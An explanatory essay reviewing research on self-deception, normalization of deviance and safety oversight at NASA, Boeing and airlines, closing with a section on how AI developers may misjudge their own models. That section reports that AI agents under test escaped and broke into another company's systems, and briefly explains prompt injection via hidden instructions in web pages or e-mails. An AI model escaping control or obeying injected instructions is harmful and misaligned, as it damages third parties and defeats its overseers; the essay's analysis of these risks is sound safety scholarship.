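The students in Oprea and Yuksel's experiment exchanged only numbers. In *Are Biases Contagious?*, Grunewald, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) let people talk and found that conversation reduced the bias in one version of their experiment but not in another.

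Researchers paired players online and had player A divide a sum of money with player B. A could split it evenly or keep most of it. Half of the B players later had the same choice with a second sum, while the rules required the other half to split it evenly. The researchers then asked each B what A had probably done. A did not know which kind of B they were paired with, so B's options gave B no evidence of what A had done. But a B who was tempted to keep most of the second sum had a motive to believe that A had kept most of the first.

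Among players who decided alone, 62 percent of the tempted Bs believed that A had been selfish, compared with 42 percent of the Bs who had no choice to make. When each B first chatted freely with another B in the same position, the figures were 44 and 37 percent. Talking with someone who had the same motive therefore reduced the bias from 20 percentage points to 7, as Trivers's expectation about people with common interests would suggest. An echo chamber would have increased the bias.

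In another version, the researchers showed the players two opposing arguments about A's likely behaviour before they chatted or answered. The bias was 10 points among those who decided alone and 16 among those who chatted. That increase could easily be due to chance, but the difference in chatting's effect between the two versions was statistically significant. The conversations were much the same in both. Players who already had an argument for the convenient belief seemed less influenced by a partner who contradicted it, although the study's design could not establish the reason.

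So discussion does not always worsen a motivated group's judgment. It may help if members have to give reasons and can hear objections, and help less if someone has already supplied an excuse. Shuttle managers usually had a written rationale for flying before they met to discuss a problem. For example, the group that reviewed the foam in October 2002 heard an argument that the tank project had prepared. But a written rationale also gives critics something to challenge, and the players' two short arguments are a poor substitute for an engineering analysis.

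### A test of contagious ignorance

Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025), in *Heads in the Sand*, directly tested the version of Bénabou's theory in which people choose whether to find out. To create an outcome people would dread, they told 465 participants at the University of Nottingham that they might have to listen to four minutes of distressing screams through headphones. Each participant could learn at once whether the screams were coming or wait to find out. The more members of a group chose to learn at once, the quieter any screams would be for the whole group. Although learning at once was free and helped everyone, 29 percent declined.

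The researchers told some groups that 80 percent of the people in an earlier group had avoided finding out, and told others that 20 percent had. They said that if the new group behaved the same way, the volume would be about 90 on a scale of 100 in the first case and about 60 in the second. On average, people expected 59 percent of their own group to avoid finding out in the first case and 37 percent in the second. When participants believed that most others would avoid the news, the share who avoided it themselves rose from 24 percent to 33 percent. Bénabou predicted this, since other people's ignorance makes the bad outcome worse and therefore harder to face.

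Imitation is a rival explanation. In four studies with 760 people, University of Zurich researchers found that people copied one another's choices about whether to learn how their actions affected others, and that avoiding this information seemed more acceptable when it was common. To distinguish imitation from dread, Sonderegger and colleagues asked people how they expected to feel after good news and after bad news. Those who thought most others would avoid finding out expected bad news to feel worse but good news to feel the same. Imitation alone would not obviously explain that difference.

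The average conceals large differences between people. The researchers also asked the participants what they would do for each possible share of avoiders in the group:

- 42 percent would always find out
- 9 percent would never find out
- 21 percent would avoid the news only if enough others did
- 19 percent would avoid it only if few others did
- 9 percent switched back and forth.

For nearly one person in five, then, other people's ignorance was a reason to look. Such people limit how far ignorance can spread, but Bénabou's original model does not include them. The mix of people made a great difference in the researchers' simulations. When one group member in ten always avoided the news and the rest followed the majority, the typical share of avoiders was 22 percent, but it rose to 100 percent when two in ten always avoided the news.

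The evidence for contagion is not yet strong. The difference between 24 and 33 percent was barely statistically significant. The main test also treats the 465 people as independent, although the researchers assigned whole sessions, only 17 in all, to one version or the other. Controlling for information about the participants made the estimated effect somewhat larger, which is reassuring. The experiment also tested whether strategic ignorance spreads, rather than denial, because nobody received a warning and then explained it away.

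### Passing on bad news

A warning can also fail because the person who has it doesn't want to deliver it. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named it in 1970. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they wanted to show that people hold back a message simply because it is negative. Their volunteers learned that another participant, who was due to arrive soon, had received a phone call with good or bad news from home. The volunteers usually mentioned the call, but they were less likely to say what the news was when it was bad.

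Later researchers have reproduced the effect many times, and Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, calls it robust. They disagree about whether messengers worry about how they will look or dislike causing distress. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment in which 309 people passed on good or bad news in person, by text message or by e-mail. They were more reluctant when the news was bad, whichever channel they used. In contrast to earlier work, the pattern fitted a private fear of upsetting the recipient better than a concern for appearances.

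How an organization can encourage engineers to report bad news depends on why they withhold it. Leaders can promise not to punish engineers who worry about their reputations, but that promise will not help an engineer who hates to disappoint people. Either motive can keep an engineer quiet without an order from anyone. However, the experiments mostly concern personal news, and the recipient of a technical warning may be grateful for it. An engineer who fears an explosion also has a much stronger reason to speak than a volunteer with a telephone message to pass on.

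Sonderegger and colleagues describe an experiment by Suvorov and colleagues in which team members were more willing to share good feedback about their own ability than bad. The teams became overconfident, and the weaker ones made worse investments as a result. Each member may have held back only a little, but the others did not allow enough for the missing feedback.

Rank can also make it harder to intervene or speak up. Harper, Kidera and Cullen (1971), in *A Study of Simulated Airline Pilot Incapacitation*, had captains in a flight simulator pretend to become subtly incapacitated while landing. In about a quarter of the flights, the plane hit the ground because the first officer did not take over. The first officers may have been deferring to the captain, but some may not have realized in time that anything was wrong. Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*,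 avoided that ambiguity by describing a colleague's error to pilots and asking what they would say. Captains tended to choose commands, while first officers tended to choose hints.

When Pettit said on Flight 90 that something didn't seem right, he may have been giving a hint of this kind or, as Galison suggests, he may simply have been uncertain. We cannot tell which from these studies.

### From students to launch managers

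Unlike most accident investigators, experimenters know the right answer and what each person privately believed. They can also assign motives at random, so when tempted players in Grunewald and colleagues' game think worse of their partners, the temptation must be the cause. Thiokol's managers, however, differed from their engineers in training, duties and loyalties as well as in what they had to gain.

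None of these experiments shows whether self-deception grows or shrinks as the stakes rise. A participant in Munich could win €3 for an accurate belief and €15 for persuading someone, while a launch manager might lose a career by delaying flights and might kill seven colleagues by misjudging the danger. Higher stakes strengthen both the temptation to believe what is convenient and the reasons to be careful. Expertise might help, but the near-miss effect appeared among people with experience of the hazards.

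Laboratory groups also last only about an hour, and their members are mostly strangers who can give an unpopular answer without having to work together the next day. They haven't been selected by an organization that promotes confident people and drives out those who complain. If organizations do select people this way, individual differences too small to matter in an experiment could become large at the top of an agency. But having more time can also protect organizations from self-deception, because engineers have months to run another test or ask a colleague.

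Self-deception probably can't explain much at NASA without something of this sort, because the measured effects are small. In the first Munich experiment, expecting an audience raised the average belief from 57.8 percent to 62 percent, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2. The shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 differed from the engineers' 1 in 100 by a factor of about 1,000, and it would take about 40 successive shifts of the Munich size to cover that gap.

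## Surveys, incident records and tests of countermeasures

Researchers have to study working organizations to find out whether anything magnifies the small laboratory effects in practice. They have mostly studied organizations that had a disaster. Such studies can trace how a danger came to seem normal, but they can't show that this process makes a disaster more likely.

### What disaster studies leave out

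Suppose that 1,000 organizations run dangerous machinery, that the normalization of deviance is under way in 950 of them, and that ten have a disaster. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Disaster | No disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| No normalization | 0 | 50 | 50 |

An investigator who studies the ten disasters will find normalization in all of them. But the organizations with normalization, shown in the top row, had a 1.05 percent chance of disaster, compared with 1 percent for all 1,000 organizations, so finding it barely helps an inspector predict a disaster. If disasters struck at random, all ten would still fall in the top row about 60 percent of the time.

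Now suppose that normalization had occurred in only 100 of the organizations, including all ten that had disasters. The risk of disaster would be 10 percent with normalization and zero without it, and the probability of all ten falling in that group by chance would be less than one in ten billion. The investigator's ten case files would look the same as before, because only the organizations that nobody investigated would be different.

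On the eve of the Challenger launch, managers made the same mistake by comparing the damaged flights with one another and leaving out the 17 undamaged ones. Researchers sometimes acknowledge the problem. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) chose Challenger, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes because each left a thorough record. They write that the cases establish how such processes work, "not how often they end in failure".

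### A review of 33 studies

Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, reviewed research on the idea across high-risk industries. They searched four databases in February 2021 and found 147 papers on the normalization of deviance or of risk. They dropped papers on other subjects, 20 whose full text they couldn't get, and four that discussed only the space shuttles. Of the remaining 33, 14 were about health care, nine about energy and process industries, and ten about other fields such as rail, aviation and firefighting.

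One member of the team extracted the relevant passages and sorted them into seven themes, including production pressure, leadership and the absence of bad consequences. The themes describe much the same cycle as Vaughan's, except that it involves shortcuts rather than anomalies. For example, clinicians may disconnect a patient's monitors before the anaesthetic has worn off, to free the operating room sooner. On some railway journeys, drivers see cautionary signals the whole way and come to take them less seriously.

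Of the 14 health-care papers, 11 mentioned production pressure but only three mentioned people growing used to a danger, compared with eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries. Sedlar and colleagues suspect that the habit of blaming individuals in medicine keeps such problems hidden. Hospital dangers also fall mostly on patients, so staff may have less fear to lose through familiarity.

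Sedlar and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies they reviewed. Most were conceptual essays, case studies or analyses of accident reports, which the usual grading tools do not suit. The reviewers instead accepted a paper's presence in the databases as a sign of quality. They describe their own model as preliminary and untested.

Barkett and colleagues nevertheless cite the review as consistent evidence of normalization "in every sector examined", and infer that normalization is a structural feature of organizations that manage risk under competition. The review cannot support that inference, because it included only papers that discussed normalization and so was bound to find it in every sector. It also has the selection problem, since many of the papers start from an accident.

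In contrast, Bogard and colleagues, in one of the review's papers, observed that shortcuts in the oil and gas industry rarely cause serious safety problems and often help a company reach its targets. If that is generally true, the real world is more like the table above, with normalization nearly everywhere and disaster rare.

Sedlar and colleagues also describe a count of the anomalies NASA reported on shuttle missions. The number fell as successful flights accumulated before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The researchers who made the count thought staff had stopped reporting familiar anomalies without fixing them. But a maturing vehicle would also produce fewer anomalies, and a count of reports cannot distinguish between these explanations.

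### What airlines learn from near misses

Airlines provide better evidence, because there are many of them and few of their near misses end in a crash. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007 to test what makes an airline safer. Their model compared each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between careful and careless airlines could not produce the result.

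Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that carried no clear warning. Some of the improvement after their own accidents might have happened anyway, because an airline that has just had an unusually bad year will usually have a better one next. This is a weaker explanation for the improvement after other airlines' accidents.

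An airline learns from a near miss if the event fits a recognized category that has caused accidents before, according to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*. But airlines can miss other warnings, as they did before the Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 accident in March 2000. The pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California, and the plane went through a metal fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots had made such approaches before without trouble, so nobody had counted them as near misses.

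The result agrees with the laboratory studies in which people felt safer after a lucky escape. Airlines seem to learn from alarming near misses, even though those call for the most expensive changes. If airlines mainly dismissed evidence because it was unwelcome, we might expect them to resist these near misses most. So they probably miss more lessons because they fail to recognize danger than because they don't want to see it. But alarming events also attract regulators and are harder to explain away, which may be why airlines learn from them.

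Some near misses are ambiguous even to experts. Researchers counted how often aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision at four American airports in one month. No two aircraft collided on a taxiway at those airports that month. Kennedy airport in New York had eight such near misses in 148,883 encounters, and Memphis had five in 16,433, so the rate at Memphis was almost six times as high. Memphis may have been more dangerous, or its controllers and pilots may have been better at working close together. With so few events, some of the difference could also be chance.

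### Highly reliable organizations and their critics

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, chose cases of success rather than failure. They studied organizations that ran hazardous operations and very rarely failed, such as air traffic control and the Navy's aircraft carriers. They described leaders who put safety first, backups for people as well as machines, constant training, and junior staff with the authority to stop an operation. In one often repeated story, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on shore until the crew found it, and the next day his superiors commended him at a ceremony.

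The political scientist Scott Sagan tested these ideas against the record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of close calls in the files, although the record had looked reliable because no weapon had ever detonated by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, this triggered the takeoff alarm for nuclear-armed fighters at a base in Wisconsin. An officer stopped them on the runway.

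Sagan concluded that backups can create new dangers, as the alarm did, and can encourage people to take more risk. He also doubted that organizations learn well from close calls, since the people who report them have reasons to protect themselves and their units. Here he agreed with Perrow, who thought some accidents were inevitable. Barry Turner and Nick Pidgeon were more hopeful. As Sedlar and colleagues summarize their view, warning signs nearly always precede a disaster, and people can prevent it by dealing with them.

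La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* that Sagan had credited his group with a more optimistic theory than it held. The evidence did not settle the matter, because both sides could cite the same close call. Those who believed in reliable organizations could point to the officer who stopped the planes, and sceptics to how near the planes came to leaving. The Berkeley group had also chosen successful organizations to study, and without comparable ones that failed, it could not show that commending honest sailors kept the carriers safe.

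### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Neither side in that debate wrote much about companies that certify their own products. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented example. Two crashed within five months, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Much of what follows comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

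Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing originally designed it to act only at high speed, in conditions airliners rarely meet, and to move the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let the software act at those speeds too and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees.

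MCAS used data from only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. Boeing had built a safer version for an Air Force tanker. It used at least two sensors, pushed the nose down only once per activation, and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the stick.

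Boeing employees raised concerns about the MCAS flight-control software before the crashes. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and found the result "catastrophic". In December 2015 an engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. In June 2016, after another test pilot had found the software working against him, an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot could fight the software and gradually lose the plane's balance, which is what happened on both flights.

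Boeing also had a motive to play MCAS down, because it wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the new plane without simulator training. In June 2013 employees agreed to describe the software as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring a "greater certification and training impact". On the morning of 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version. Three hours later the chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official, who did not know of the redesign, agreed. The committee could not determine whether the chief technical pilot knew of it.

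### Self-certification and the 2016 survey

The FAA lets employees of aircraft manufacturers carry out many safety checks on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans (87 percent) to Boeing. It at first kept the approval of the safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated that too in the last few months before it certified the plane in March 2017.

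That same November, Boeing surveyed more than 520 of its delegated staff. Thirty-nine percent said they had experienced undue pressure, and four-fifths of those said they had experienced it more than once. When the committee asked Boeing's chief executive about the figure, he pointed out that 97 percent understood how to report such pressure.

The survey is good evidence that many of these employees felt a conflict between their employer's interests and the public's. It does not show how often they gave in, whether the pressure concerned MCAS, or how Boeing compared with other manufacturers. Later evidence is similar. When the FAA interviewed 32 of Boeing's delegated staff in 2021, 35 percent voiced concerns about their independence, The Tico Times reported. In a survey of about 2,100 manufacturing employees in May 2024, only 47 percent agreed that schedule pressure did not lower their team's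 standards, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024).

One cannot conclude from the MAX alone that self-certification makes aircraft more dangerous. Other manufacturers' employees also do some of the FAA's reviewing (Fortune, 2024), so most American airliners that never crashed went through similar checks. A fair test would compare many delegated approvals with many that the FAA made itself, but nobody seems to have done one, so regulators have had to decide without it. In July 2026, after an eight-month review, the FAA again let Boeing certify its own newly built 737 MAX and 787 planes as airworthy (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). In November the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of the FAA's oversight of manufacturers.

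It is unclear whether Boeing was deceiving itself. It held favourable evidence to a looser standard when it relied on pilots' typical reaction time of about four seconds and set aside the test pilot's ten seconds. Boeing employees also deliberately tried to keep regulators' attention away from MCAS, but they were worried about cost, and nothing in the record shows that they expected a crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found it "difficult to know" whether Boeing's silence was deception or poor judgment.

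According to the committee, the 2013 strategy also spread the idea within Boeing that there was no need to burden pilots with information about MCAS. If so, some employees came to believe a story that their colleagues had devised for outsiders, which is closer to Trivers's theory than anything in the Challenger record. The parallel is imperfect because the people who devised the story may never have believed it. Vaughan's account also fits, because a draft FAA review after the Lion Air crash concluded that Boeing had complied with the rules.

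### Training crews to speak up and to listen

These cases suggest several remedies. Researchers have measured how team training affects deaths and how independent auditing affects pollution. The argument for incident reporting, premortems and organized dissent depends on small experiments, indirect evidence and good sense.

Airlines developed crew resource management around 1980, after a series of crashes in which a junior crew member had noticed the problem. It teaches junior crew to state concerns plainly and repeat them, and captains to invite those concerns and act on them. Eduardo Salas and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 studies of the training. Trainees generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators, but the reviewers could not tell whether it made flying safer. Fatal accidents have become so rare that an airline would need decades to detect a difference, and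 engines, simulators and warning systems improved over the same years.

Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied 108 American veterans' hospitals during the introduction of team training modelled on aviation's. The surgical death rate fell by 18 percent in the 74 hospitals that had received the training and by 7 percent in the 34 that had not. But the trained hospitals began with a higher death rate, 17 per 1,000 operations compared with 15, and both groups ended at 14, so the trained group may have been returning to normal after a bad period. However, the death rate fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme, which is some evidence that the training helped. The hospitals were not randomly assigned to training, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

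Such training addresses the authority gradient, so it should help when one person sees a danger and another does not, but much less when the whole crew shares a false belief. It is also unclear whether it would have helped at Boeing, where engineers did speak up and colleagues answered them politely.

### Confidential incident reporting

In 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Partly in response, the FAA set up a confidential reporting system in 1976 and had NASA run it, so that the FAA, which could punish pilots, would not learn the names of those who filed reports.

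The evening before the Lion Air crash, the same plane had the same MCAS fault. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out what was wrong, and the crew cut power to the stabilizer and landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer's movement or the switches the crew had used to stop it, and the next crew did not have that information.

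Reporting is probably worthwhile, as such stories suggest, but its benefit is hard to measure because the reports are voluntary. A rise in their number may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have come to trust the system. The best indirect evidence is the study by Madsen and colleagues, which suggests that airlines use near misses only when the danger is already plain. As well as collecting reports, someone therefore has to recognize which unremarkable ones matter. An LSE review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* describes the rules of thumb that airline investigators use to interpret brief lapses of this kind.

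Staff also have to believe that reporting is safe. In 2024 the FAA published an expert panel's report on Boeing. The panel held more than 250 interviews and found that employees doubted whether the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. The obstacle may be simpler in hospitals. Sedlar and colleagues describe a hospital where staff stopped reporting common problems because the online form was so awkward and the response so slow.

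### Safety staff with their own money

Safety staff seem likely to report problems more honestly if they are independent, since people find it hard to criticize whoever pays them. The best evidence for this comes from pollution auditors rather than safety staff. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which they assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants polluted less.

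The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of funding. It also dealt with routine pollution, which anyone can measure again the next day, and the risk of a rare explosion is harder to remeasure. An auditor who writes down a false reading is usually lying, and independent pay may do less for an inspector who sincerely shares the company's optimism.

NASA's reforms after Challenger were not a real test, because the safety staff never received the independence that the Rogers Commission recommended. After Columbia the agency created an engineering and safety centre with its own funding, and the shuttle flew 22 more times without a loss. But the shuttle had previously lost two crews in 113 flights. If its risk had stayed exactly the same, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been

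(1 − 2/113)^22 ≈ 0.68.

A record like that would occur two times in three if the reforms had achieved nothing.

### Premortems and dissent

In a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein popularized, a team imagines before starting a project that it has already failed, and each member writes down why. Klein argues that this lets people who have doubts voice them without seeming disloyal. He also wrote that imagining an event as already past improves people's ability to identify its causes by 30 percent, citing a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. But the experiment measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct, and the effect came from treating the outcome as certain rather than from placing it in the past.

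Klein and two colleagues later asked students to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its advantages and disadvantages did. This is useful only if they were overconfident, and a premortem might lower confidence in a good plan as much as in a bad one. Barkett and colleagues recommend premortems and independent safety staff, but offer no data on whether either prevents accidents. A premortem takes little enough effort to be worth trying anyway. It might have done little the night before the Challenger launch, because Roger Boisjoly had already explained how the joint could fail and his managers wanted numbers.

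An organization can also appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the favoured plan. Charles Schwenk's (1990) review of experiments found that people decided better after hearing such a critic than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. Sincere disagreement seems to work even better. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that groups produced more and better ideas when a member really held the minority view than when someone was assigned to argue it. An assigned critic may make a group more comfortable, because its members can feel that they have considered the other side.

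Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) came closest to testing the double standard that marks self-deception. They had groups of employees and managers discuss a business decision and then choose further articles to read. Groups that agreed from the start preferred articles that supported their choice. Real disagreement within a group reduced this preference more than a devil's advocate did. No lives or contracts were at stake, and the researchers measured what people chose to read, not what happened afterwards.

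Managers cannot order people to disagree sincerely, but they can choose people who already do and give them some power. Thiokol had two sincere dissenters on the night of the teleconference, but four managers overruled them. The team that checked the shuttle's flight software was assigned to find fault, which should have made it less effective than sincere dissenters, according to Nemeth's findings. But the team could find errors by running the programs itself, so it did not have to persuade anyone by argument alone.

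## Why AI developers might misjudge the safety of their own systems

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, largely certify their own products, as Boeing did with much of the 737 MAX. No AI accident has yet led to an inquiry like those into the shuttle losses. The argument that these companies may be deceiving themselves, or growing used to danger, therefore relies mostly on comparisons with other industries.

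### How a developer decides to release a model

A developer begins with a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published one after a summit in Seoul in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of these documents. In an if-then commitment, the company says it will take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated level of capability. OpenAI, for example, has a threshold for models that can automate an entire cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target.

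The company then tests the model, sometimes with outside help, and staff report the results to its leaders. At OpenAI, a group of internal advisers reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, but the leaders make the final decision and may do so without the group. A board committee can review their decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the source of these descriptions, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. A low score shows only that a company has committed itself to little, since it may do more or less than it promises.

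The company that develops an AI system also chooses which dangers to look for, decides how much of each is acceptable, runs most of the tests and interprets the results.

### Four mechanisms from older disasters

Barkett and colleagues argue that this arrangement exposes AI developers to four mechanisms they find in the histories of Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. NASA had mature procedures and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, whereas the AI companies are young and face all four mechanisms at once. Because the mechanisms operate through safety procedures, a company could complete all of them and still drift towards disaster.

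AI developers face production pressure from competition among a few companies and from rivalry between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues say this pressure has shifted the burden of proof onto those who urge caution, as happened on the eve of the Challenger launch. Their evidence is thin. The four works they cite include a mathematical model of an AI race and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, neither of which documents how any company decided to release a model.

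An if-then commitment that requires precautions only when tests show that a model is dangerous leaves those who suspect danger to prove it. Requiring precautions whenever the company cannot rule danger out shifts the burden of proof to those who want to release the model. Several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a danger threshold, which suggests that at least some of them were asking for evidence of safety.

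The effect of competition is more visible where companies measure their own risk against their rivals'. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer released equally dangerous models without them, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If every company allowed itself to release a model 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one already available, the accepted risk after ten such releases would be about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10), although no release was much worse than the one before. This would be the same gradual slide that Vaughan found at NASA, but across a whole industry.

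Past success can give developers false assurance. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible disaster after release, Barkett and colleagues say, developers treat this as confirming both the model and the tests. The reasoning is circular if the tests missed a danger that has not yet had occasion to appear. But the record is no longer clean. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into another company's systems. Airlines learned from near misses when the danger was obvious, so AI developers might learn more from an incident this alarming than they did from many uneventful releases.

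Structural secrecy at AI companies means that safety researchers, product teams and leaders work apart and respond to different incentives, so a worrying result may never reach the people who make decisions. Barkett and colleagues point to researchers who resigned and said publicly that their companies put products before safety. These resignations are ambiguous evidence of structural secrecy, because people often resign after their leaders have heard an objection and rejected it. In that case the problem is power, as Perrow said of Challenger, rather than missing information.

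Barkett and colleagues consider the erosion of independent oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four mechanisms. The word "erosion" doesn't quite fit, because AI companies never had a regulator like the FAA that could delegate its work to them. The expertise needed to judge these models also accumulates in the companies that build them. California and the European Union now have rules that refer to safety frameworks, but the developers still write those frameworks.

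Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Anthropic committed to roughly annual outside reviews, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review would probably have found little wrong at Marshall, because Vaughan showed that the staff there had followed their procedures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a broader review, in which auditors also check whether a company actively looks for hidden faults.

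### Trusting a model because nobody has attacked it

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger made a narrower argument about companies that build products on language models, in an essay quoted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025). These models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when someone is trying to mislead them. In an attack called prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or an e-mail, and an AI system that reads the text follows them. Companies nevertheless let such systems take actions with real consequences, and some stop having people check the output because "it worked last time". Rehberger thinks these companies are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

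A period without harm is weak evidence that a product is safe. Suppose that each month there is a 1 percent chance of a serious attack on a product. The product has a 98.8 percent chance of getting through a year unharmed if it stops 90 percent of attacks, and an 89.7 percent chance if it stops only 10 percent. A year without harm therefore gives the company little basis for telling whether its product stops most attacks or few.

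Attackers also choose when to attack, whereas the shuttle's O-rings were no more likely to fail when the cargo was more valuable. As companies give AI systems access to more money and private data, attacking them becomes more rewarding, so the past rate of attacks may be a poor guide to the future.

This argument fits Vaughan's sequence closely, because each uneventful use becomes the baseline for trusting the system a little further. But a company may also understand prompt injection and accept the risk because the product sells. Willison asks whether anyone will care about the problem before an attack causes enough economic harm to make headlines. If customers would bear most of that harm, a company could knowingly neglect the danger.

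### An inference from Trivers's theory

Following Vaughan, Barkett and colleagues treat the people involved as sincere but mistaken. Trivers's theory offers a reason why their mistakes might favor their own interests. This argument is an inference from the theory, not a finding about any company.

1. An AI developer has to persuade investors, regulators, recruits and customers that its models are safe, or at least that it can keep them safe.
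2. These audiences can seldom check. Companies often rely on private tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Outsiders therefore have to judge the people who speak for the company.
3. People who believe what they say are more convincing, so the company has reason to promote them. Those who think the company reckless may never join, or may leave.
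4. The people who decide on releases will then tend to be people who were already convinced.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company will describe how it will "confirm internally and show externally that the safeguards are sufficient". Engineers who want to confirm that a safeguard works should focus on its weaknesses, but people who want to convince outsiders have reason to pass over them. On Trivers's theory, the need to persuade others would also distort private judgment, especially if the same people did both jobs.

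The third step is the weakest. In the Munich experiment, private confidence made contestants slightly more persuasive in face-to-face interviews. Readers of a written framework can't look for signs of doubt in the writers' faces or voices, so the theory should apply better to executives who meet investors and officials than to the staff who draft documents.

A researcher could test the inference by asking staff, in confidence, how likely they think a model is to cause serious harm. The inference would gain support if staff became more optimistic after taking jobs that involved reassuring outsiders, while colleagues with the same information did not.

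Some firms may instead gain from stressing danger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" for its Mythos model, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. As the head of a competitor, Altman had his own reasons for saying so, but a company that warns of its model's hacking skills is also advertising how capable the model is. By Trivers's logic, such a company might come to believe its models are more dangerous than they are.

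A company that benefits from telling people both that the technology is dangerous and that it is the right company to handle it can still be overconfident, because it may overrate both its models and its safeguards. This example also weakens the inference, since the theory can explain too much fear as well as too little. Anyone who applies the theory therefore has to specify beforehand which audience matters most to a company and what that audience wants to hear.

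### Tests not run and thresholds left vague

A company can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. Nine of the twelve developers scored zero on commitments to search for kinds of risk that nobody had identified, and the other three scored at most 10 percent. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that developers also try to control what outside evaluators examine and how reports present the results.

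Most of the companies promise to act if a model gives an attacker something like "meaningful uplift", but they don't define how much help is meaningful. None sets a measurable target for its safeguards, such as stopping 99 percent of attempts to bypass them. A company with a threshold this vague can test its model and have no obligation to act on the result.

According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic had not defined its threshold for cyberattacks, and in February 2026 it dropped the category from its policy but kept testing for the capability. Anthropic was still finding out what its models could do, so this is not strategic ignorance in the strict sense. But the company was no longer committed to responding to the results in a particular way.

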